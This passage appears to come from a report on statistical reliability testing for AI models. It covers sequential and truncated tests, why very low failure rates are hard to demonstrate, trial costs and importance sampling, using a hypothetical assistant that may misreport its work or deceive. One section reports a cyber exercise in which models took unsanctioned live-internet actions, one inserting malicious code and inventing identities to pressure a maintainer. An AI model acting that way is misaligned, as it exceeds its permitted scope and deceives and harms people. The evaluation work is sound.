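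A fixed-duration test can end early only in rejection. Plan XII-D rejects a model at its fourteenth failure, so a model that fails 1 time in 100 would be rejected after about 1,400 trials. A model with no failures after 18,000 trials must still complete the remaining 800, because the risks in the table are calculated on the assumption that every accepted model has finished the test.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

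Wald's sequential test can accept early as well as reject early. The tester updates a single number after every trial and stops when it becomes small enough or large enough. This number is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the record so far if the model is exactly at the tolerance, divided by the probability of the same record if the model is exactly at the design target. After n trials with r failures, it is

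L = (p_max / p_good)^r × ((1 − p_max) / (1 − p_good))^(n − r)

With p_max at 0.001 and p_good at 0.0005, each failure doubles L. Each success multiplies L by 0.9995, so about 1,385 successes cancel one failure.

Writing α for the producer's risk and β for the consumer's risk, the rules are:

- accept when L falls to β / (1 − α) or below
- reject when L rises to (1 − β) / α or above
- otherwise run another trial

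With both risks at 10 percent, the limits are 1/9 and 9. Every record that ends in acceptance is at most one-ninth as likely for a model at the tolerance as for a model at the design target. The same bound holds for the sum over all accepting records, which is the chance of passing. So if a model at the design target passes 90 percent of the time, a model at the tolerance passes at most 10 percent of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the limit for rejection.

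Taking logarithms turns the limits into rules that a tester can apply by counting:

accept when n is at least 4,391 + 1,386r

reject when n is at most 1,386r − 4,391

These are two parallel lines on a plot of failures against trials, and the test continues while the failure count stays between them. A model with no failures passes after about 4,390 trials, and each failure adds about 1,390. If the assistant misreports fuel checks on trials 900 and 2,600, it can still pass at about trial 7,160 if it makes no more mistakes. The earliest possible rejection is at the fourth failure, if it comes by trial 1,153. A fifth failure leads to rejection if it comes by trial 2,540.

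Plan III-D, the Department of Defense handbook's sequential plan with the same nominal risks and ratio, has almost identical acceptance rules. It accepts at 4.40 times the lower test value if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 1.39 times the lower test value to that requirement. It rejects a little sooner, since a third failure leads to rejection if it occurs by 0.70 times the lower test value, or 700 trials here.

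A sequential test is consistent with the earlier warning against testing until the tally looks good, because the tester sets both lines before the first trial and counts every failure. A tester who starts again from zero after a failure discards that evidence. In a sequential test, the same failure doubles L, and it takes more trials without a failure to bring L back down.

A laboratory that runs a hundred copies of the assistant at once will receive results in batches, with some tasks finishing before others. It should number the tasks in advance and count the results in that order. Otherwise, if failed tasks tend to take longer than successful ones, the record could cross the acceptance line before the failures are counted.

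The number of trials saved depends on the model's failure rate. Without a cap on its length, the test takes about 12,000 trials on average for a model at the design target and about 10,000 for a model at the tolerance, compared with 18,800 for the fixed plan. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 needs only about 5,100 trials. A model that fails 1 time in 100 is usually rejected at its fourth failure, after about 400 trials.

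### Setting a limit on the length

A model whose failure rate lies between the design target and the tolerance can stay between the two lines for a long time. A tester therefore *truncates* the test by setting a maximum number of trials and failures in advance. Under Plan III-D, the maximum number of trials is 20.6 times the lower test value. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, a model passes if it reaches 20,600 trials with 15 or fewer failures, and is rejected if it fails a sixteenth time at any point.

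This limit exceeds the fixed plan's 18,800 trials. SaRS, the British source on demonstration plans, notes that a sequential test, even when truncated, has a longer maximum duration than a fixed test of the same requirement, but a shorter expected duration if the equipment is good. A program office has to budget for the maximum duration.

Truncation also changes the risks, because some models pass or fail at the limit without crossing one of Wald's lines. The handbook adjusts for this by lowering the limit for rejection, following Epstein and Sobel. The true risks of Plan III-D are still 12.8 percent each, rather than the nominal 10.

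Managers may also want to stop a test early to save money or meet a deadline. The handbook lets a program manager recalculate the consumer's risk during the test and consider accepting early if the risk hasn't risen seriously. For instance, after 3,000 trials without a failure, L is 0.22, which is the acceptance limit for a consumer's risk of about 20 percent. The handbook advises against stopping a test that is heading for an early rejection. As with lowering the confidence level after a failure, having the option to stop early raises the buyer's risk from the start, so the buyer should know about it before testing begins.

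### How quickly a poor model is rejected

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) provides recent data for trying out these rules. The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, the model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

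If each run is a trial and a run with at least one unsanctioned action is a failure, the exercise produced 10 failures in 122 trials. The fourth failure came no later than run 116, because six more followed it. The sequential test for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 rejects if the fourth failure comes within 1,153 trials. A similar test for a tolerance of 1 in 100, with a design target of 1 in 200, rejects if it comes within 118. Both tests would therefore have rejected before the end of the exercise, whatever the order of the runs. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce four or more failures in 122 trials about 8 times in a million.

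However, a demonstration test is meant for one model, and these counts combine seven. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued and nine of the 10 failing runs. With nine failing runs in 43, it would have failed both tests on its own record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one failing run in 35, too few runs to accept or reject it under either plan. The other five models had no failing runs, but their 44 combined runs were only about 1 percent of what a single model would need to pass at 1 in 1,000, so even a good model couldn't pass at that tolerance in an exercise this short.

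The runs did not represent ordinary use. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to the model to be unsolvable within its intended scope. Models in later runs also found and reused accounts left from earlier runs, so the runs weren't fully independent.

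Failure was also defined retrospectively. Nobody had told the models to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, and investigators identified the actions by reviewing transcripts. The headquarters assistant, by contrast, would have a written statement of its limits before the first trial. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is under other conditions, so the rate of 10 in 122 shouldn't be used as a failure rate in deployment.

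### How defense testers choose the risks

The 10 percent risks in the worked example are stricter than much defense practice. *Test and Evaluation for Reliability*, by Freeman and Dickinson, uses the 80 percent confidence level common in defense testing. In its example, a system with twice the required MTBF has an 87 percent chance of passing a test that lasts 10 times the required MTBF. For the assistant, with a required failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that means 10,000 trials with seven failures allowed. A system with only 1.5 times the required MTBF would need a test twice as long for a comparable chance of passing.

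Roltsch recommends a discrimination ratio of 3 rather than the more common 2 because it shortens the test by at least 40 percent when both risks are 20 percent. He describes 80 percent confidence as the minimum for critical or high-risk purchases and 70 percent as an option for buyers willing to accept more risk. SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* gives 5 to 20 percent as the typical producer's risk in tests of availability, the share of time that equipment is ready for use.

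Hardware programs accept these risk levels mostly to limit the cost of testing. DOT&E plots curves for the howitzer with zero to five failures allowed. Plan XIV-D, with risks of about 20 percent and a ratio of 2, calls for about 490 hours of howitzer testing, or 27 missions, and allows five failures. For the assistant, it calls for 7,800 tasks. Firing a howitzer for another 490 hours is expensive, but another 7,800 simulated tasks may cost little beyond the scoring, so a buyer of language models has less reason to accept a 20 percent risk than a hardware program does.

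Many defense systems have failed to demonstrate their requirements even at these levels. The National Research Council reports a department estimate that 41 percent of operational tests of major systems met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, but 20 percent did between 1996 and 2000. Freeman and Dickinson cite a 2015 assessment in which about half of the systems under the department's oversight met their reliability requirements.

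Some of those systems were unreliable, but short tests probably account for part of the record. Freeman and Dickinson note that many operational tests are too short to demonstrate the reliability requirement with statistical confidence. In their example, a system must average 100 hours between failures. An early test of 723 hours had five failures, an average of 145 hours, but the 80 percent confidence interval ran from 78 to 297 hours. A later test of 7,052 hours had 49 failures and almost the same average, but its interval ran from 119 to 175 hours, so only this test demonstrated the requirement with confidence.

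### Whether to permit a number of deceptions

The tolerance determines how much deception a buyer accepts in use, while the permitted number of failures is a rule for judging the test evidence. A buyer may find it unacceptable that a model can deceive its operator 13 times and still pass, but this objection partly confuses the two. A model that fails 1 time in 2,000 will mislead someone at the headquarters about once every four days, whether it passed Plan XII-D or passed a zero-failure test by luck.

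The objection is stronger when failures differ in severity. Plan XII-D counts a wrong statement about one battalion's fuel the same as a false report that conceals a leak of unit positions. The AISI runs have the same problem, because the run with the invented identities counts as one failure, as would a run with one minor breach. A buyer could reasonably accept thirteen minor failures but refuse the model after a single serious one.

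Hardware testers separate failures by severity. Freeman and Dickinson point out that most failures in testing don't force a crew to abandon its mission, so a requirement that counts only abandoned missions misses many of the faults that drive up maintenance costs. They recommend also setting a requirement that covers all failures of mission-essential components. Roltsch wants the buyer and maker to agree, before the test, on severity categories and on rules for deciding which part of the system is responsible for a failure.

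For the assistant, the buyer could set two rules for the same 18,800 trials: no more than 13 failures in total, and no severe ones. With no severe failures, the buyer could be 95 percent confident that the severe-failure rate is below about 1 in 6,300. Like any zero-failure rule, the second rule puts the maker at risk of having a good model rejected. A model with a severe-failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would break it 17 percent of the time. If that model's overall failure rate were at the design target, its chance of passing both rules would be about 75 percent, assuming the two results are independent.

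The published plans don't work if severe failures are weighted, for example by counting each one as five ordinary failures. The plans' risks come from a formula for counting equal events, and a weighted score varies more from test to test than a simple count with the same average. The tester would have to calculate new limits, which requires knowing how often severe failures occur.

The scorer should also check whether the permitted failures have something in common. If all 13 came from the 1 percent of tasks where two databases disagree, the assistant would have made false reports on roughly one in 14 of those tasks and still passed.

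## The case that low failure rates cannot be demonstrated by testing

The tolerances so far have been round numbers, but for a failure that must not happen even once, such as a leak of unit positions, the buyer must calculate the tolerance from how often the headquarters will use the assistant. Every task is another chance of a leak, so heavier use requires a lower failure rate per task, which takes a longer test to demonstrate. Researchers working on aircraft software faced this problem decades ago and concluded that no practical test could demonstrate the rates that aircraft needed.

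### From the number of uses to a tolerance

If the assistant will handle N independent tasks in use, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, as in a zero-failure test. To keep the chance of any failure under 5 percent, this probability must be at least 0.95, so

p ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/N) ≈ 0.051/N

where 0.051 is −ln(0.95). By the success-run formula, demonstrating a rate of p with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Replacing p with 0.051/N gives about 58N trials, so the test is 58 times as large as the deployment, whatever the value of N.

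The headquarters generates 10,000 tasks in 20 days. For that many tasks, the failure rate must be below about 1 in 195,000, and the test requires 584,000 trials, which is more tasks than the headquarters generates in three years. For 1,000,000 tasks, or about five and a half years of use, the rate must be below 1 in 19.5 million, and the test requires 58.4 million trials, or 320 years' worth of tasks.

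A less cautious buyer still needs a large test. At 80 percent confidence, the ratio of test size to deployment size falls from 58 to 31. If the buyer also accepts a 20 percent chance of a failure in use, it falls to 7. The test shrinks to the size of the deployment if the buyer settles for only 50 percent confidence that the chance of a failure in use is at most 50 percent.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, set a tolerance for language models in the same way. They propose that a model understands a subject only if it scores well on average and almost never gives a ridiculous answer. If "almost never" means a 95 percent chance of getting through 100 questions without one, the model can give a ridiculous answer at most about once in 2,000 questions. They find that 1,000 clean answers are too few to show this and that 10,000 are enough. (The minimum is about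 5,800.)

The argument applies only to failures that the buyer wants to avoid altogether. A headquarters that can tolerate one false statement every two days about a fuel check needs a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, no matter how many years it uses the assistant.

### Life-critical software

The best-known versions of the argument appeared in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. To distinguish this system from one that is ten times worse, with a low risk of accepting the worse system or rejecting the better one, the tester would have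 to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli wrote that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment on six programs, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli saw two remaining options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring whether a system meets it, and found neither appealing.

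Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why repairs bring diminishing returns. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In their example, a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

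Littlewood and Strigini also explain why anyone would require such low rates. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, even that rate leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. They considered the requirement reasonable because an airliner has many critical systems.

They then asked what a long run without failures is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a run of t₀ hours, the probability of lasting another t hours is

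t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. By the same formula, the assistant needs 19N clean trials for a 95 percent chance of completing N tasks without failure, or 19 million trials for 1,000,000 tasks. This is fewer than the 58N trials the classical test requires, because the formula averages over the possible failure rates, while the classical test uses the highest rate that the evidence allows.

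Software may still be very reliable even if testing cannot demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that years of use in many copies have shown some complex products, such as the Bell system's telephone switches, to be very reliable. They claim that nobody could have known this from testing before the switches went into service.

Their most practical suggestion was to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power allowed designers to assume a failure probability no better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software each time it was called on, and plants relied on separate, redundant safety mechanisms for the remaining reliability they needed. A headquarters could do the same by having a simple mail filter block every address not on the approved list. A leak to such an address would then require both the model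 and the filter to fail.

### Test miles for automated cars

The same argument reached a wider public through automated driving. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a report on the study, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for American drivers. This is the rule of three with miles in place of trials. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

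The test driving needed ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the kind of harm and what the developer wants to show. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars go on sale.

Their conclusion depends on the word "alone". Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Strigini, co-author of the 1993 paper on aircraft software, defending the study. Strigini says the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety, and if the car and the way people use it stay the same. A developer who has other good evidence doesn't need all the miles. The argument therefore limits what a demonstration test can show by itself, but it doesn't rule out having good reason to trust the car.

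### Eight public safety test suites

Kaur applied this reasoning to language models in a July 2026 preprint that audits eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. Kaur calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would complete a suite without a failure. The preprint calls this the false-certification probability, and it is the same calculation as the consumer's risk.

| True failure rate | 250 items | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
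|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 requests has a 59.4 percent chance of completing AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. Even on the largest of the eight suites, the chance is 12 percent. But for a model that fails on 1 in 100 requests, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep that chance below 5 percent.

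Showing that a new model is better than an old one is harder. If the old model fails 1 time in 100 and the new one fails half as often, a tester needs to run about 3,700 items on each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A test using AdvBench would have a 23 percent chance.

Kaur calculated the audit's results from the sizes of the suites and assumed failure rates, and did not run any models. Two of the suites don't measure unsafe compliance. XSTest's 250 items are safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The table is still correct for any test with the same number of independent trials.

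Developers' private tests can be similar in size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioral audit as its most comprehensive alignment test, covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) puts the number at roughly 2,000. If each scenario were an independent draw from ordinary use and none produced a failure, the audit would support a failure rate below about 1 in 670.

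Kaur then argues that below a certain failure rate, no test of feasible size can provide useful evidence of safety. That rate depends on the largest feasible test, which Kaur sets at 100,000 trials. If a model completes that many trials without a failure, the odds that it fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate drop by less than half when the given rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger test suites and rely on other kinds of evidence. The mathematics is sound, but the preprint doesn't derive the figure of 100,000 from prices or computing capacity. If a tester can run ten million trials, the limit falls to about 1 in 7.2 million.

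### Running identical copies in parallel

The best reply to all these arguments is that a laboratory can run many identical copies of a model in parallel, which it can't do cheaply with missiles, aircraft or cars. A hundred copies working on two-minute tasks would take about eight days to run the 584,000 trials for a deployment of 10,000 tasks. Ten thousand copies would take the same time to run the 58.4 million trials for a deployment of a million tasks. Calendar time, which made the tests of 1993 absurd, is therefore a minor obstacle if the laboratory can get the computing capacity.

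Butler and Finelli also considered testing each input faster than the system would receive it in use. The expected test time is the number of inputs in a mission, multiplied by the time to test each one and divided by the required failure probability. For a controller that handles ten inputs a second, this came to 1.14 million years. For a system that received only one input a day, with each taking a tenth of a second to test, it fell to 1.3 years, and at one input a month, to 16 days. They accepted that testing could demonstrate very high reliability in such a slow system, but did not pursue the case because their subject was real-time control.

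The headquarters assistant, which receives a task about every three minutes, is much closer to the slow systems. But a trial takes about two minutes, nearly as long as the gap between tasks, so almost all the time saved comes from running copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli also warned that a tester must decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

Twenty years after making their argument, Littlewood and Strigini conceded part of the reply to it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. They also wrote that they had never set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, as some readers believed, because the limit depends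 on the system, the evidence and the money available.

Even with parallel copies, a person or program has to write a realistic new task for nearly every trial. The headquarters will send thousands of different requests, and giving a thousand copies the same request shows only how the model responds to that one.

### What a trial costs

The cost of a trial is the cost of running the model, writing the input and scoring the record. Published prices cover only running the model. They are set per million tokens, which are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*, Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens at its release in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. A model working through a long task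 rereads its record at each step, and suppliers charge less for rereading text stored in a cache. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5's cache cost $5 per million tokens to store and $0.20 to read back.

The table below uses the Opus 5.5 prices for three kinds of trial, with no bulk discount. The token counts are assumptions:

- A short prompt uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Much of the output is reasoning, which users of Opus 5.5 can't switch off, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) notes.
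- A two-minute task for the headquarters assistant stores 20,000 tokens, rereads 200,000 and writes 5,000.
- A three-hour task stores 1 million tokens, rereads 50 million and writes 500,000. Tasks of this length are realistic, since one early tester had the model audit and repair a 200,000-line codebase in just under three hours.

If a model also writes the inputs, it is assumed to produce 1,000, 12,000 or 250,000 tokens per trial. If a model scores the records, it reads each one once and writes notes.

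Leyton-Brown and Shoham put human scoring at $5 to $50 an item in 2024 and used $10 in their estimate. The table uses $10 for short prompts. The other human costs are assumptions based on the time a careful person might need.

| Cost of one trial | Short prompt | Two-minute task | Three-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $0.022 | $0.24 | $25 |
| Input written by a model | $0.022 | $0.24 | $5 |
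| Record scored by a model | $0.016 | $0.12 | $5 |
| **Total, automated** | **$0.06** | **$0.60** | **$35** |
| Input written by a person | $5 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Record scored by a person | $10 | $25 | $200 |
| **Total, by hand** | **$15** | **$125** | **$1,225** |

Multiplying these totals by the number of trials in a zero-failure test at 95 percent confidence gives the cost of the whole test, rounded to two figures:

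| Tolerance | Short prompts, automated | Short prompts, by hand | Two-minute tasks, automated | Two-minute tasks, by hand | Three-hour tasks, automated | Three-hour tasks, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $18 | $4,500 | $180 | $37,000 | $10,000 | $370,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $180 | $45,000 | $1,800 | $370,000 | $100,000 | $3.7 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,800 | $450,000 | $18,000 | $3.7 million | $1.0 million | $37 million |
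| 1 in 100,000 | $18,000 | $4.5 million | $180,000 | $37 million | $10 million | $370 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $180,000 | $45 million | $1.8 million | $370 million | $100 million | $3.7 billion |

The reply from parallel testing largely succeeds for short prompts. Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials is far too low as a general limit, because that many trials would cost about $6,000 if a model writes the requests and scores the answers. If people do both, the same trials cost $1.5 million, which many evaluators would find prohibitive. Whether testing can demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000 for short prompts therefore depends mostly on whether the buyer trusts a model to do this work.

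Long tasks are expensive even when a model does everything. At $35 a trial, a test for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 costs about $10 million, of which $7.5 million is for running the model. Some tasks take much longer than three hours. Help Net Security quotes a software developer who left Opus 5.5 working unattended for over 18 hours. If costs grow in proportion to time, running one such task costs $150, and a test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 costs about $450,000, excluding writing and scoring.

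The estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra's prices for input and output are two and a half times as high, while a smaller model might cost far less. Inputs that differ only in names and numbers are cheap to produce but poor substitutes for distinct tasks. Human scorers could also read only the records that a model flags as doubtful, which would put the cost somewhere between the two columns.

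### Where each kind of trial becomes unaffordable

A program office with $100,000 and fully automated testing could demonstrate a failure rate of about 1 in 560,000 for short prompts, 1 in 56,000 for two-minute tasks and 1 in 950 for three-hour tasks. If people wrote and scored the tests, it could demonstrate only about 1 in 2,200, 1 in 270 and 1 in 27. The cost is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so $10 million would be enough to demonstrate rates a hundred times lower in each case.

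These limits apply to plain random sampling with no other evidence; some methods aim to demonstrate low rates with fewer trials. The limits also don't account for how much harm a failure would do. Spending $10 million to rule out a rare error in routine correspondence makes no sense, but it might be reasonable to spend that much to rule out a leak that could lead to the loss of a battalion.

Showing that the headquarters assistant has at most a 5 percent chance of any failure in 10,000 tasks would take an automated test costing about $350,000. For a million tasks, the test would cost about $35 million, although running the assistant on those tasks would cost only $240,000. Cheaper models reduce both costs but not the ratio between them, because the test always needs 58 trials for each task the assistant will perform. If lower prices lead the headquarters to use the assistant more, the test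 must also grow.

Frequent updates weaken the assurance that a given amount of testing provides. If the supplier replaces the model every month, each version handles about 15,000 tasks and needs 876,000 trials, at a cost of about $530,000 a month or $6.3 million a year. Testing one version for the whole year would cost about the same, because the number of trials depends on the number of tasks, but it would limit the chance of any failure that year to 5 percent. With monthly tests, each version could have up to a 5 percent chance of failing during its month, so the chance of at least one failure over twelve months could be as high as 46 percent.

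## The case for sampling where failures are likely

A random test for a rare failure uses most of its trials on tasks that the model is unlikely to fail. Suppose again that the headquarters assistant misreports its work mainly when two databases disagree, which happens in 1 percent of tasks. A tester who suspected this could run far more of those tasks than would occur in normal use, then give each failure on them less weight. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra members of a small group and scale down their answers.

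### Weighting each result

Let P(x) be the probability that input x comes up in use, and Q(x) the probability that the tester selects it. After n trials, the estimated failure rate is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the input's *weight*. The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester has some chance of selecting every input on which the model can fail.

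Suppose tasks with disagreeing databases make up 1 percent of use but half of a 2,000-task test. Each of these tasks has a weight of 0.02 (1 percent divided by 50 percent), and every other task has a weight of 1.98. If the assistant fails on 12 of the tasks with disagreeing databases and on no others, the estimated failure rate in use is 12 × 0.02 / 2,000, or about 1 in 8,300. A single failure on any other task would raise it to about 1 in 900.

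The weights also determine how many trials the tester needs, which for a given precision is roughly proportional to the average weight of the failures that would occur in use. A short test is enough if nearly all of these failures have small weights, because the estimate then has low variance, but even a few failures with very large weights greatly increase the variance by making the estimate depend on whether the test happens to include one of them.

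In the next table, the assistant fails on 1 in 100 tasks where the databases disagree. The last two columns give the number of trials needed to match the precision of 1,000 random trials.

| Share of test tasks with disagreeing databases | Weight of other tasks | Trials needed if other tasks never fail | Trials needed if other tasks fail 1 time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random sampling) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
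| 50% | 1.98 | 20 | 196 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 11 | 902 |
| 99.9% | 990 | 10 | 89,200 |

In the last column, only 9 percent of the failures in use come from the other tasks, but that is enough to make the most concentrated test 89 times worse than random sampling. The tester may not notice, because a test of 2,000 tasks on that plan includes only about two of these other tasks. The model will almost certainly not fail on them, so the estimate and its calculated margin of error will look excellent.

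### When 2,995 trials can replace 299,572

*Stratified sampling* is a simple version of the same idea. The tester divides the inputs into groups, tests each group separately, and adds up the failure rates in proportion to each group's share of use. With two groups,

p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

where W is a group's share and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates within the groups.

If every failure lies in 1 percent of the traffic, the overall failure rate p is 0.01 × p₁, where p₁ is the failure rate within that 1 percent. A tolerance of 1 in 100,000 overall then becomes 1 in 1,000 within that 1 percent, and 2,995 clean trials there replace 299,572 random ones. At the earlier estimate of 60 cents for an automated two-minute task, the cost falls from $180,000 to $1,800.

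The saving depends entirely on the other 99 percent of tasks being free of failures, which the 2,995 trials do not test. If the assistant failed on 1 in 10,000 of those other tasks, its overall failure rate would be about ten times the tolerance, and it could still pass the test every time.

Testing the other tasks as well eliminates the reduction in trials. To hold the consumer's risk at 5 percent wherever the failures lie, the tester needs about 3,000 trials in the region and 296,600 outside it, the same numbers as in the random test. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the guaranteed 95 percent upper bound is about 3/n multiplied by the largest weight. That weight can't be below 1, because testing some tasks more often than they occur in traffic means testing others less often. Importance sampling therefore can't shorten a zero-failure test unless the tester has other grounds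 for ruling out failures in part of the traffic.

By definition, Failure B can occur only in tasks that contain an out-of-limits request. If such requests make up 1 percent of traffic, testing 2,995 of them without a violation supports a rate below 1 in 100,000 over all tasks, at 95 percent confidence. The program office still has to estimate that share accurately, since a share of 3 percent would triple the bound. It also has to recognize every out-of-limits request, including one hidden in an incoming report.

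Failure A has no such boundary, because the assistant can misstate its work on any task. The buyer would need a separate argument that failures outside the region are very rare. If that argument supported a rate of at most 1 in 1,000,000 there, 3,324 trials inside the region without a failure would be enough.

Targeted testing is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If 1 in 100 tasks involves conflicting databases, and the assistant fails on 1 in 100 of those tasks and nowhere else, a random test takes 10,000 trials on average to produce the first failure. A test of only those tasks takes 100. A supplier would benefit from running the targeted test before paying for a formal demonstration.

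### Learning where a model fails

In these examples the tester already knew where failures were likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, describe a way to find this out during the test. They generated about 100,000 school mathematics problems from each of nine templates by varying the names and numbers. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

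The failures clustered heavily. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. On this template, 82 percent of gpt-oss's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one such failure, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24.

Kim and colleagues found such clusters with the *cross-entropy method*, an established technique for rare events:

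1. Draw a batch of problems, with every value of every parameter equally likely.
2. Run the model and keep only the problems it gets wrong.
3. For each parameter, tally the values in those problems, using the weights to correct for any values already drawn too often.
4. Move the selection probabilities a tenth of the way toward the tally, and repeat for ten rounds.

They then mixed some ordinary random problems back in and calculated the weighted estimate. If 10 percent of the problems are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the explosion in the table above.

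The saving is the ratio between the number of problems each method needs for a 99 percent confidence interval of the same width. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on a template about fruit harvests. The largest for any other pairing of model and template was about 17. With the largest number of votes for each model and 10 percent ordinary problems, the median saving across the 17 pairings with results was a factor of 4.6.

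Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when most of several attempts at a problem were wrong. This voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently on particular problems, which are easier to target. The factor of 156 came from 16 attempts per problem. The same pairing saved a factor of 2.75 with eight attempts and almost nothing (1.06) with four.

The paper's title refers to 99.999 percent reliability, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but the lowest failure rate the method measured was about 1 in 5,900. When a model made no errors on a template, the selection probabilities did not change, because the method adjusts them only in response to failures. Kim and colleagues excluded those model-template pairs from the comparison and computed an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for them.

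For a model that almost never fails, the method can estimate the failure rate but is a poor way to demonstrate it. The method produces a confidence interval, but the interval is hard to use in a pass rule. It relies on a normal approximation, which Kim and colleagues checked by repeating each test 100 times and comparing the results with an answer they had computed separately, which a buyer wouldn't have. After a run with no failures, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, however short the run. The guaranteed bound from the largest weight still holds, but with 10 percent ordinary problems it could be ten times as high as the bound from a random test of the same length.

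### From arithmetic errors to deception

Deception may well cluster too, since a model has more reason to misreport its work when the work has gone badly. The arithmetic results are weak evidence for this. Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings when errors are diffuse or when the model answers only once. The headquarters assistant acts once on each task, and a majority vote over 16 attempts would discard the occasional lies that the buyer wants to count.

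The mathematics templates also come with a short list of parameters. Nobody has such a list for headquarters tasks, so the tester would have to guess which features matter. The method also adjusts each parameter separately, so it could easily miss an assistant that lied only under a particular combination, such as a missing record, an impatient officer and a late hour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, come closer to the behavior at issue. They keep the question fixed and change the model instead. They add a chosen direction to the model's internal activations to make a copy that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

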